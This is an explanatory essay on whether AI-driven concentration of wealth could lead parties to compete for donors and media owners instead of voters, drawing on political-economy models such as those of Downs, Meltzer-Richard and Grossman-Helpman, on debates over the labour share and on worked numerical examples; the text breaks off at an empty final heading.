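# AI, concentrated wealth and elections: whether political competition could become a race to the bottom

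## The claim that political competition could become a race to the bottom

The usual defence of elections in a representative democracy is that competing for votes makes even selfish politicians serve the public. In a race to the bottom, each rival's best move leaves the people whom the competition should serve worse off, and all the rivals make that move because they have the same incentive. Some economists and political scientists argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could turn elections into such a race by concentrating economic power, so that a few people or firms control a large share of income, wealth or essential production. If AI does most of the work and a small group owns it, politicians may come to need that group's money and media more than they need everyone else's goodwill.

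The argument has five links:

1. AI concentrates wealth. Machines take over work that people did for wages, the labour share (the part of national income paid for work) falls, and the owners of capital receive the rest.
2. The owners use their wealth to fund campaigns, and they buy or already control the media through which voters learn about politics.
3. Parties adjust their programmes, meaning the policies they offer voters, to suit the people who pay for campaigns and shape the coverage.
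4. Voters fail to notice because the coverage misleads them, or they do notice and find no party that offers anything else.
5. Bad government goes unpunished, so nobody in office has much reason to govern better.

The claim depends on a chain of five steps, and any of them could fail. AI might become so cheap that its profits spread widely, campaign money might win fewer votes than donors hope, or voters might judge a government by their own rents and wages regardless of news coverage. If, for illustration, each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have about a 17 per cent chance of holding. This figure slightly understates the case for the claim, because steps can hold in part and politicians who fear no punishment can write tax and competition laws that concentrate wealth further.

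The Oxford economist Carvalho makes the most sweeping version of the claim in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), where AI companies spend new fortunes on lobbying, patronage and persuasion. He сalls this a tail risk, not a forecast. Writing for Project Syndicate in March 2024, the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz describes a similar path, in which lasting market power creates great wealth, which then funds donations, lobbying and control of information. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) warn that concentrated wealth and power would leave only a façade of democracy. Parts of this argument are open to doubt. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cautions that housing and price markups account for much of the measured rise in capital's share of income, and Jackson and Woolley concede that most of the fears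 about AI in the 2024 elections did not come true.

### Three different races

People use "race to the bottom" for at least three processes, and the remedies for them have little in common.

One way this could happen is that parties bid for the support of donors and media owners. Suppose two parties are level in the polls, and a donor offers one of them advertising that would bring in 6 per cent of the voters in return for a tax break that would put off 2 per cent. The party gains more voters than it loses by accepting. Its rival has the same reason to accept a similar offer, and once both have done so they are level again, but both programmes now include the tax break. *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994) presents a formal model of parties that choose part of their programme to attract both voters and contributions. A media owner can make a similar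 deal by offering friendly coverage. In the extreme case this becomes media capture, where a government or private interest controls formally free news media and uses them for its own ends.

Parties can also compete by deception, even without donors. If a false promise wins more votes than an honest one, honest parties lose until they copy it. *A Theory of Political Parties* (2012), by Kathleen Bawn and colleagues, describes an "electoral blind spot" where voters cannot reliably tell what parties stand for or how well they have performed. In this account, organised groups inside the parties use the blind spot to disguise what they do and concede as little policy to voters as they can. Elections still constrain these groups, but only on matters that voters can see.

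The remaining process takes place between governments, which undercut one another's tax rates to attract capital. Carvalho expects AI to intensify this competition. An AI company can place a regional headquarters in a tax haven and have it charge subsidiaries elsewhere for the use of intellectual property, which moves profits out of high-tax countries. Each government then has a reason to cut its own rate. This limits what even an honest party that owes nothing to donors can offer or deliver, because the money that would have paid for its programme is abroad. The five-link chain, by contrast, is mostly about bidding, with deception entering at the fourth link. A strict campaign finance law would not stop tax competition, nor would a tax treaty address the influence of donors.

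### Why competition should protect voters

Political economists have good reasons to expect that elections will protect ordinary voters, even from politicians who care only about themselves. The claim contradicts that expectation, which rests on three arguments older than modern AI.

The best known model of political competition comes from Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*. Downs assumed that politicians seek office only for the income, power and prestige, and that they devise policies only to win votes. Serving the public is a by-product, just as heating other people's houses is a by-product of a miner digging coal for a wage.

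A small example shows how this is meant to work. Put policy on a scale from 0 (the most redistribution) to 100 (the least), and spread 100 voters evenly along it, each of whom votes for the nearer party. Party A starts at 25 and Party B at 75, and they get 50 votes each. If A moves to 45, the point halfway between the parties shifts from 50 to 60, and A wins by 60 votes to 40. B can answer by moving to 51, which brings the halfway point back to 48 and gives B 52 votes. Only when both parties stand at 50 can neither of them gain by moving. That is the position of the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side. (Downs did not think this happens everywhere. Where most voters sit near the two extremes, a party that moves inwards loses more of them to abstention than it gains in the middle, and the parties stay apart.)

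Wealth plays no part in this. A billionaire at 90 and a cleaner at 10 each have one vote, and Downs concluded that a government facing fully informed citizens would give their preferences the same weight. He then dropped the assumption of full information, and much of the five-link chain follows from that change. Following politics takes time, and a single vote almost never decides an election, so most people have good reason to stay ignorant. Ignorant voters can be persuaded by a biased selection of facts, even if every fact is true. Persuasion costs money, and the governing party can sell "policy favors" in return for campaign contributions, friendly editorials or direct influence over other voters. Downs thought influence was bound to be unequal in a society where information takes time and money to get and wealth is unequal, even if nobody is dishonest or stupid. He did identify one limit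 on deception. Voters refuse to support a party whose conduct keeps departing from its stated ideology, so a reputation for lying would lose a party votes.

The median-voter argument assumes that a party, once elected, will do what it promised. One remedy if it doesn't is electoral accountability, the ability of voters to make politicians behave well by removing those who do not. Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, imagined an officeholder who earns a salary and also a hidden "political income". For instance, the government overpays a contractor, who returns part of the money as a campaign contribution, a lecture fee or the promise of a job. Economists call such gains rents, meaning benefits of holding power beyond what serving the public would earn. Voters can threaten not to re-elect the officeholder. Barro found that this threat is only partly effective, even with plenty of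 rival candidates, and that its effect depends on how much political income is available, on official salaries and on how often elections take place.

Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, added that voters cannot see what politicians do, only how things turn out, which is partly luck. In Ferejohn's model the result is the incumbent's effort multiplied by circumstances that the incumbent alone observes. Voters set a cut-off, re-elect anyone who reaches it and dismiss anyone who does not. Say the cut-off is 20 and another term in office is worth 12 units of effort to the incumbent:

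| Circumstances | Effort needed to reach 20 | What the incumbent does |
|---|---|---|
| Good (multiplier of 4) | 5 | Supplies 5 and stays |
| Middling (multiplier of 2) | 10 | Supplies 10 and stays |
| Bad (multiplier of 1) | 20 | Supplies nothing and leaves |

If voters set the cut-off for re-election too high, politicians give up and take what they can before they leave office, while a cut-off that is too low lets them stay in office with little effort. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, summarises the idea as leaving politicians just enough rent that the fear of losing it limits their misbehaviour.

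Voters in this model ignore promises, including the challenger's. They can threaten to remove the incumbent only if a challenger is willing to take over. They also have to judge the incumbent by a common measure, such as the state of the whole economy. If each group looks only at what it got for itself, the incumbent can play the groups against one another, and Ferejohn found that voters' control then weakens greatly. It seems to follow that concentrated wealth could weaken this control without changing any votes. If a firm offers a minister a lucrative job after politics, the minister has less reason to fear losing office.

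The third argument bears most directly on inequality. Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, asked how much redistribution a majority would choose if the government taxed all earnings at one rate and shared the proceeds equally. If five people earn 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100, the mean is 50 and the median voter earns 40. A tax of 20 per cent costs that voter 8 and pays back 10, a gain of 2. If the richest person's earnings then rise to 350 while the others' stay the same, the mean rises to 100. The same tax still costs the median voter 8 but now pays back 20. The median voter gains 12 instead of 2, and so has more reason to vote for a higher tax.

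What stops the median voter from taxing everything away is that people work less when taxes rise. If ȳ is mean income, y the median voter's income and t the tax rate, the preferred rate in the model satisfies

t = (ȳ − y) ÷ (−dȳ/dt).

The tax rate preferred by a voter with median income equals the gap between mean and median income divided by how fast mean income falls as the tax rate rises. That rate is higher when the gap is wider and lower when taxes discourage work more. A voter who does not work wants the rate that raises the most revenue.

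Applied to AI, this reasoning implies that a race to the bottom is less likely. The more AI enriches a few owners, the more the majority stands to gain from taxing them, and the more votes a party could win by offering to do it. Anyone who expects parties to serve capital has to explain why vote-seeking politicians would not make that offer. However, Meltzer and Richard's model includes only earnings, not capital, so it may not apply to an economy of machine owners. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017) also note in *Inequality and the Size of Government* that empirical studies often reject the model's prediction.

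*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, financed by a tax on capital. To limit inequality over the long run, the payment has to grow in step with capital income, so capital owners would have a reason to lobby for it to grow more slowly. The majority would outvote them if Meltzer and Richard are right, but may never get to vote on the issue if the five-link chain holds.

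### What would count as narrowed choice

The claim that electoral choice has narrowed can be tested if it means that at least one of three things has happened: party programmes have moved away from what the majority prefers, issues that matter to the majority have dropped out of campaigns, or challengers who would raise those issues cannot compete. The complaint that "the parties are all the same" is too vague to test, and on Downs's account the sameness may even be good.

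For programmes, where the parties stand relative to the median voter matters much more than how far apart they are. On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, with the median voter at 50, two parties at 50 offer hardly any choice, yet the majority gets what it wants. Two parties at 25 and 75 both miss the median, but on opposite sides, and voters can swing between them. If the parties are at 70 and 75, either could win easily by moving to 60. If both stay put year after year, something must be deterring them, and the threat of lost donations or hostile coverage would be an obvious possible explanation.

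A party's distance from the median voter therefore doesn't prove that donors have captured it. Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, lists about fifteen assumptions behind the convergence result and argues that relaxing almost any of them makes the parties diverge. Primary elections, for example, can separate the parties without any influence from donors, because candidates must first please their own side. In one model that Grofman describes, with voters spread evenly, the typical supporters of the two parties end up a quarter and three quarters of the way along the political scale, where Downs's parties began.

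Parties normally talk most about subjects on which voters already trust them, so one party's silence on an issue is weak evidence of a race to the bottom. Stronger evidence would be an issue on which most voters want action and which every party with a chance of winning avoids. Downs included fair competition in his definition of democracy, which rules out winners who use their office to cripple the losers, but real rules are often less fair to challengers. Grofman observes that the two big American parties often collude on formal rules that hinder new ones. Because this happens without AI fortunes, evidence for the claim would have to show something more, such as able candidates who are legally free to run but cannot reach voters without the backing of a few donors or media owners.

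This definition would not cover one outcome. Suppose owners use their media to move the median voter from 50 to 70, and both parties follow. By every test above, the parties are serving the majority and choice is no narrower than before, but the owners have got the policies they wanted by changing what voters want.

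## How AI could concentrate income and wealth

AI could concentrate wealth in two ways. It could replace workers, or a few AI companies could gain market power (the ability to keep prices well above costs) over something that every other business needs. Either could happen without the other. For example, AI could put most people out of work even if hundreds of suppliers competed to sell it. A single supplier could also overcharge businesses while everybody still had a job.

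### When machines replace workers

People own capital much more unequally than they earn wages, so a shift of income from labour to capital favours the rich even if nobody buys or sells anything. Suppose the richest 1 per cent receive 10 per cent of all labour income and 35 per cent of all capital income. With a labour share of 60 per cent, their share of total income is

0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 35% = 20%.

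If the labour share falls to 30 per cent, it becomes

0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 35% = 27.5%.

Each percentage point of income that moves from labour to capital adds a quarter of a point to the income share of the richest 1 per cent. Even if the labour share fell to zero, they would receive no more than 35 per cent of all income unless their share of capital income also rose.

The richest households might receive a larger share of capital income without buying any more capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by an economist and a podcaster, predicts that AI will raise the return on some kinds of capital much more than on others. Property makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and cheap houses can't be used to make chips or robots. Company shares should do far better, and the richest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of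 publicly traded shares in 2023. The last column below shows what would happen if those households received 54 per cent of all capital income.

| Labour share | Richest 1% receive 35% of capital income | Richest 1% receive 54% of capital income |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% of all income | 27.6% of all income |
| 30% | 27.5% | 40.8% |
| 0% | 35% | 54% |

If the richest 1 per cent received only 10 per cent of capital income, the same as their share of wages, labour's share of national income could fall to zero without increasing their share of total income. The effect on inequality therefore depends as much on who owns the capital as on how many jobs AI replaces.

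Pay can rise even if the labour share falls. If the economy triples in size while the labour share halves, total wages rise by half. How much owners can spend on politics relative to everyone else depends on shares of income, but voters deciding whether to punish a government may care more about whether their own pay has gone up.

Nobody can confidently predict which workers AI would replace first. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) compares models of how vulnerable different occupations are and finds that their forecasts differ widely. Policy also affects how quickly AI replaces workers. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) want governments to change tax rules that encourage companies to acquire AI systems rather than hire people.

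### When every business depends on a few suppliers

In Carvalho's scenario, a few AI companies come to dominate the world economy. It begins when governments that fear losing to China and badly need economic growth exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy, intellectual property and data protection. If a government refuses, its companies may fall behind or build their data centres in undemocratic countries.

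The state then becomes a partner of the AI companies by helping to pay for development, and Carvalho expects it to favour a few companies over the rest. Private investors would spread their money among many firms with modest but useful products, whereas a government racing China wants the most capable model and backs whichever company seems most likely to build it. The government also has to protect that model, because a trained model is a very large set of numbers that a thief could copy remotely, and the copy might help somebody design a weapon. To protect it, AI companies work more and more closely with intelligence agencies and military contractors, until the boundary between the industry and the security state disappears.

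Government backing lets these companies raise money more cheaply than other firms can, and they use the money to buy land, energy suppliers, chipmakers and businesses that apply AI. Economists call this vertical integration, in which one company owns successive stages of production. Many owners would be glad to sell, because their businesses would earn more under the state protection and lighter regulation that AI companies get. Small signs of such integration had appeared by January 2025. Amazon had bought a nuclear-powered data centre for $650 million, and Microsoft had signed a purchase agreement with a company that hopes to deliver fusion energy by 2028.

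In the last step, AI companies extract their customers' profits. For example, an accountancy firm that pays its staff $10 million a year might replace them with an AI company's software for $2 million, reorganise itself around the software and save $8 million a year. Some years later, the AI company raises its price to $9 million. Going back to human accountants would cost at least $10 million, so the firm pays, and the AI company now takes $7 million of the $8 million saving. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Carvalho thinks that accounting, clerical work, customer support, marketing and consulting are the most exposed.

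All this fails if the firm can buy its AI elsewhere. If a rival sells equally good AI for $2.5 million, the first supplier cannot charge much more than that. To keep prices higher, the leading companies would have to act together, which Carvalho thinks would not be difficult if the government had limited their number and relaxed competition law for them. A few exemptions and a nuclear-powered data centre would lead to an industry that absorbs much of the world economy only if each of the many steps in between favoured the industry.

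Carvalho also describes an alternative in which AI turns out to be cheap and the leading companies have no lasting advantage. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It matched the leading closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic and supposedly cost $5.58 million to train, probably less than a tenth of what the American companies had spent. If challengers can keep doing this, the accountancy firm can download a substitute when its AI provider raises prices, and no AI company can coerce a business or a country by cutting off its service.

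An open-weight model can have this effect without being the best. A model slightly behind the leaders would probably do bookkeeping nearly as well, which would keep the price of the leading models close to the cost of running the free one. But a small lead could be worth a great deal in a lawsuit or a cyberattack, where the aim is to beat an opponent who also has AI. Open-weight models should therefore protect customers from high prices better in routine work than in contests.

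Carvalho gives several reasons why market power might survive anyway. The most advanced systems may still need enormous amounts of computing power, at least to run, and the leaders can apply DeepSeek's methods with far more hardware. A government worried about weapons could restrict who may develop or use AI, which would give the leaders a legal protection from competition that they otherwise lack. Profits could also go to companies that build applications on AI models. In the late 1990s investors expected suppliers of internet equipment, such as Cisco, to make the most money, but Google, Facebook and Amazon made it by building services on the internet. Companies that sell AI applications could also grow very large, and faster than those companies did, because they would not have to hire many people to expand. Carvalho expects this to concentrate the economy less than control of the models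 would.

Cheap AI would not protect wages, and it could well speed up the replacement of workers. But with strong competition, customers would keep more of the gain through lower prices. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from railways went to the people whose goods the trains could now carry, and only a little to the railways' owners and engineers.

### "Capital in the 22nd Century" and its critics

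Trammell and Patel's essay takes its title from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, a 2013 book by the French economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argued that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so inequality tends to grow across generations unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a war destroys large fortunes. Trammell and Patel think his argument is wrong about the past but probably right about a future with advanced AI.

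They argue that it was wrong about the past because machines needed people to operate them. Suppose an economy has 100 machines that earn their owners $10 each, and the owners double the number. If there are too few workers to use them all, the return on each machine might fall to $4, which would reduce the owners' total income from $1,000 to $800. Wages would rise because employers with idle machines would compete for workers. If the new machines need no operators, the return might fall only to $7, and the owners' income would rise to $1,400.

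Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment for each worker, σ is about 2. In the standard model, with K for the quantity of capital and L for the quantity of labour,

capital income ÷ labour income is proportional to (K ÷ L)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ).

Whether capital accumulation raises or lowers capital's share of income depends on whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above or below 1. If capital starts with 40 per cent of income and the amount of capital per worker quadruples, capital's share rises to about 57 per cent when σ is 2 but falls to about 14 per cent when σ is 0.5. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour in the American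 economy. On that evidence, capital accumulation has helped to limit inequality so far.

Trammell and Patel's forecast requires this to reverse. They define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute. Labour then no longer limits production anywhere, extra machines stay useful however many there are, and the owners' share of income approaches 100 per cent. Small differences in how fast investors' fortunes grow would also compound. A fortune growing at 7 per cent a year doubles relative to one growing at 5 per cent in about 37 years, and a poor but talented person would have no wages with which to catch up. Eventually nearly everything would belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to whichever of their heirs saved most. Trammell and Patel do not predict when any of this would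 begin.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would get anywhere near 100 per cent. For that to happen, either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which people have even a relative advantage, or capital would have to grow forever. Capital can grow forever only if the return on each new machine stays above a minimum, no matter how many machines already exist. That return has to cover what savers want for waiting, perhaps 3 per cent a year, plus the value the machine loses. AI hardware loses value quickly because the rapid progress that makes machines good at replacing people also makes older machines obsolete. If it loses 30 per cent a year, the return on new machines has to stay above 33 per cent a year permanently.

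Albrecht therefore thinks capital's share might rise to 60, 70 or 80 per cent and stop there. That would refute the essay's most extreme conclusion, but it would not much reassure anyone worried about elections. At a capital share of 70 per cent, the richest 1 per cent receive between 27.5 and 40.8 per cent of all income, as the middle row of the table above shows. The first link in the chain requires machines to replace people easily across most of the economy, but it does not require labour to become anywhere near worthless.

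In Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), the economist Garett Jones offers two thought experiments in which capital's share falls to zero instead. If people and machines always need each other, an astronomical number of machines would make each one nearly worthless. If machines replace people perfectly, they could become so plentiful that, like air, they have no price. Both cases illustrate that owners need some scarcity to earn anything, though neither is a prediction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects to assumptions that the essay leaves unstated or barely defends, including a world stable enough for people to pass wealth to their descendants.

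Another objection is that people will go on paying for things only humans can provide, such as live music. Trammell takes this seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. Hold L at 1, and let prices reflect how much satisfaction a little more of each would add. At K = 2, labour receives about 12 per cent of spending. At K = 5 it receives about 52 per cent, and at K = 10 about 99 per cent, because by then people have so many machine-made goods that they hardly value another one. A weak taste for the human touch could keep the labour share high.

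Trammell still expects the labour share to fall towards zero. People may spend their money on other things that will stay scarce, such as natural resources and beautiful beaches. In contests such as war, litigation, marketing and political persuasion, each side wants more than its rivals have, so spending need not level off. Because time is also limited, someone who prefers driverless taxis would not take a taxi with a human driver even if it were free. Even if the labour share did hold up, a few star performers might collect most of it, leaving typical workers no better off.

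### Whether taxes could offset the concentration

Trammell and Patel conclude that a worldwide, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht replies that workers would bear much of the cost. Suppose savers insist on earning 5 per cent after tax. If the government takes half of all capital income, an investment has to earn 10 per cent before tax, so nobody will build a machine that would earn 7 per cent. With less equipment, workers produce less and earn less. If every country charged the same rate, savers couldn't avoid the tax by moving their money abroad, but Albrecht thinks the problem would remain because they could still spend the money instead of investing it. Albrecht mentions taxes on consumption or land as alternatives.

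Meltzer and Richard argue that a majority will vote to tax a rich minority, but AI could change how heavily it wants to do so. Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. But they also expect a tax on saving to slow growth more than it does today. If the effect is as large as Albrecht fears, even a perfectly informed majority might choose to tax the owners of AI lightly, so low taxes on capital would be poor evidence that donors had captured the parties.

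### What the measurements show so far

Workers' share of American income fell to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) compares this with 63.9 per cent in early 2000 and reports that corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion, or 9 per cent, in the same quarter of 2026. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a fall in the labour share from 63.9 to 52.8 per cent would add nearly 3 percentage points to the income share of the richest 1 per cent.

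Another measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), this share was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter, putting 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Pay has not necessarily fallen, because profits may have grown faster.

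AI probably explains little of this long decline. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the Bureau's measure fell from a peak of 66.2 per cent in 1960 to mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so most of the fall since 2000 came before companies had anything like today's AI. GDN Online attributes the decline to weaker trade unions and globalisation, among other causes. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says that the recent productivity gains so far also predate AI. The latest drop in workers' share was fast, from 53.7 to 52.8 per cent in three months, but one quarter of data is too little to separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects wages and profits.

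Money has concentrated more visibly in the AI industry itself. By Carvalho's figures, the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia rose from $338 billion in November 2022 to more than $3.3 trillion at the end of 2024. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to build $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* concludes that the cost of computing has already magnified the concentration of capital. But companies that spend heavily may not make high profits. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that specialised AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year, so a company with $100 billion of them has to earn $30 billion a year just to replace the lost value. If competitors also force prices down, a company can grow quickly and still lose money.

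Wealth was already very unequal before AI could have had much effect. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Pensions spread some of the gains from AI, since workers whose retirement savings are in the stock market receive part of the profits. But 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and in 2023 the richest tenth of households held 93 per cent of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half held 1 per cent.

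Ordinary savers also have little access to companies that have not gone public. These companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. A pension saver can own a little of OpenAI indirectly, through Microsoft's stake, but founders, early employees and large private investors receive most of the gains a company makes before it goes public. The longer AI companies stay private, the less of their growth will reach pension savers.

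## Why parties may compete for capital instead of voters

The owners of AI could receive a third of national income and still cast only a tiny share of the votes. A party that wants to win has reason to favour them only if they can bring in other people's votes or do damage that other people would blame on the government. Owners can bring in votes by funding campaigns, and they can do damage by investing abroad, which reduces jobs and tax revenue at home.

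### Trading informed votes for uninformed ones

Baron (1994), in *Electoral Competition with Informed and Uninformed Voters*, divided the electorate into informed voters, who know what each candidate would do and vote on that basis, and uninformed voters, who are swayed by campaign spending. A candidate who promises an interest group a favour loses some informed voters but can spend the group's contribution on winning uninformed ones.

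The outcome depends on the kind of policy. Some policies, such as a tax exemption for a single company, benefit one firm or industry and cost everyone else so little that nobody organises against them. Baron found that candidates adopt different policies of this kind once enough voters are uninformed, and that the gap between the candidates widens as the uninformed share grows. When a policy affects everybody, as the general rate of tax on profits does, both candidates in the model take the position of the median informed voter. Donors in this part of the model take the candidates' policies as given and contribute only to help the one they prefer, so they contribute nothing when the candidates are identical. If Baron is right, one company could buy a private exemption much more easily than the rich as a class could buy a low tax on capital.

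In a model published in 1996, Grossman and Helpman removed this protection by letting donors make their gifts depend on policy. Each party has fixed views on ideological questions such as abortion, and chooses its economic policies to win as many seats as it can. Interest groups first let the parties know how much they would give for which policies. The parties then choose their programmes, collect the money and campaign. The groups do not have to state their offers publicly. For example, politicians who support gun control already know not to expect money from the National Rifle Association.

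A donor in this model pays only enough to replace the votes a party loses by making a concession. If a tax break would lose a party 2 per cent of the vote among informed voters, the donor has to fund enough advertising to win back 2 per cent among uninformed ones. When a single group does this with both parties, both programmes change, but each party wins the same share of seats as it would have without any donors. A researcher who compared spending with election results could therefore find little effect and miss the influence on policy. The bargain works only if spending can win some votes, which is an empirical question.

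The result can be written as a formula. Let u be the share of voters who are uninformed, h the effect of an extra dollar of spending on them, f the number of informed voters who switch in response to a small change in policy, and q the chance that the party's programme becomes law. With one organised group, each party behaves as if it were trying to maximise

q × (the group's benefit) + [(1 − u)·f ÷ (u·h)] × (the average informed voter's benefit).

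If f and h are equal, the weight on informed voters falls from 4 when a fifth of the electorate is uninformed to 1 when half is uninformed and 0.25 when four fifths are.

The party more likely to win does more for donors, because a promise from a likely loser is worth little. Close elections therefore give voters some protection. Grossman and Helpman suggest that term limits might also help, because popular incumbents can turn their popularity into donations. When there are several donor groups, what they expect of each other can matter more than a party's popularity. If each group thinks the others will back the less popular party, each has a reason to court that party as well, and their combined money can win it a majority.

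Donors in the model rarely give just to help their favourite party win. Such a gift benefits every group that prefers the same party, so each would rather let another group pay. At most one group per party gives for this reason, and only if it has an unusually large stake in the outcome. Stakes that large would be more likely if AI concentrated wealth, because one company might then have as much to gain from a tax cut as thousands of smaller firms combined have today.

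### A worked example

The following illustration is simpler than either model. Policy x runs from 0, which the voters want, to 1, which the donors want. When a party moves towards the donors, its share of the vote changes at the rate

u·h·c − (1 − u)·k.

Here u and h have the same meaning as before, c is the money a party gains per unit of policy, and k is how strongly informed voters react to policy. The first part of the formula is the gain among uninformed voters, and the second is the loss among informed ones. The two are equal when u = k ÷ (k + h·c).

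Suppose h·c is 0.3 and k is 0.2, so the threshold is 40 per cent. If 30 per cent of voters are uninformed, a party that moves to the donors' ideal, at 1, gains 9 percentage points and loses 14, so it stays where it is. If 50 per cent are uninformed, it gains 15 and loses 10, so it moves. Its rival has the same incentive, and both parties end up at 1 with their original vote shares.

The parties move all the way in this example because each extra dollar wins as many votes as the last. The final column of the table shows what happens if each extra dollar wins steadily fewer votes, falling to none at x = 1.

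| Uninformed voters | Change in vote share from moving all the way to 1 (constant returns) | Where both parties end up (constant returns) | Where both parties end up (diminishing returns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 points | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | +5 points | 1 | 0.33 |
| 60% | +10 points | 1 | 0.56 |
| 80% | +20 points | 1 | 0.83 |

The threshold is still 40 per cent, but parties that cross it now go only part of the way.

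AI could change every term in the formula. Wealth affects c most directly. A tax cut of one percentage point on profits of $10 billion is worth $100 million a year to the owners. If AI raises those profits to $100 billion, the same cut is worth $1 billion, and the owners can afford to offer ten times as much for it. If h·c tripled to 0.9, the threshold would fall from 40 per cent to about 18 per cent. But what donors can afford is only an upper limit on what they give. In Grossman and Helpman's model, donors never pay more than they must, so larger fortunes might increase parties' concessions more than donations.

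Better-targeted messages would raise h, but a flood of them might lower it if people learned to ignore political advertising. Chatbots could reduce u by working out what a party's tax plan would cost a particular household, or increase it by misleading people. The effect depends on how persuasive and accurate the chatbots are.

k could also rise or fall. Somebody who has lost a job to AI and lives on a government payment has more at stake in tax policy than somebody with a secure salary, which could raise k. If k doubled to 0.4 and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise to about 57 per cent. If h·c also tripled, the threshold would be about 31 per cent, so on these invented numbers the extra money would outweigh the higher k. But k could fall if voters became more divided over other issues. Grossman and Helpman found that parties can neglect economic policy more safely when those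 divisions are deep, because few voters will switch. For example, a voter who chose a party for its views on abortion is unlikely to leave it over a tax break.

### Why more inequality can mean less redistribution

Meltzer and Richard expected a majority to vote for higher taxes as the gap between mean and median income widened. *Redistribution in a Model of Voting and Campaign Contributions* (Campante, 2011) explains why taxes might rise at first as the gap widens, then fall as it widens further. In this model, people can vote or give money. No single vote or gift changes the result, but rich people give more, so parties move towards what rich people want.

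The blog Healthcare Economist describes a 2006 draft paper in which people donate in proportion to their income and parties use the money to get their own supporters to vote. Rising inequality then has two opposite effects on redistribution. The median voter's income falls further below the mean, so that voter wants more redistribution, but the party of the rich also collects a growing share of the donations and so turns out more of its supporters. The first effect is larger while inequality is low, but beyond some critical level the second is larger and redistribution starts to fall.

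A small example suggests why money might eventually influence parties more than votes do. It uses the five people from the earlier explanation of Meltzer and Richard's argument, who earn 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100, and raises only the richest person's earnings. In the draft, people who earn more than the mean want no redistribution, and everyone else wants a tax rate of 1 minus the ratio of their own income to the mean.

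| Richest person's earnings | Tax rate the median earner wants | Money given by people above the mean for every $1 given by people below it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $1.78 |
| 350 | 60% | $2.33 |
| 3,500 | 95% | $23.33 |

From the first row to the second, the median earner's preferred tax rate triples, while the advantage in money grows by less than a third. From the second row to the last, the advantage in money grows tenfold, but the preferred rate can rise only a little because it cannot exceed 100 per cent.

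Campante found that inequality raises contributions to Republican presidential candidates but not to Democratic ones, which fits the model. Healthcare Economist points out that in the draft Campante tested only the effect on contributions, not whether redistribution rises and then falls as inequality grows. Without an estimate of the level of inequality at which redistribution starts to fall, the result cannot be used to predict whether a further rise in inequality caused by AI would increase or reduce redistribution in a given country.

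There is better evidence that rich people donate more when they have more money. Larcinese and Parmigiani, in *The Vicious Spiral of Political and Economic Inequality*, studied the American tax reform of 1986, which cut the top rate of income tax from 50 to 28 per cent. They found that the tax savings increased individual contributions, mostly from wealthy neighbourhoods and from the highest earners within them. The richest tenth of neighbourhoods supplied about 40 per cent of individual contributions in 1980 and almost 55 per cent in 2020, while the share of the poorer half fell from almost 30 per cent to less than 15 per cent.

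But the extra money does not look much like payment for the tax cut. Both parties gained about equally, and how a legislator had voted on the reform made no difference. Politicians with good social connections or a privileged background gained most, and Larcinese and Parmigiani infer that many donors give because they enjoy the company of influential people like themselves. Such gifts could still pull both parties towards the views of the rich, since politicians would meet a disproportionate number of rich people while raising money. The equal gains are harder to reconcile with Campante's model, in which the rich mainly finance one party.

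### What could stop the race

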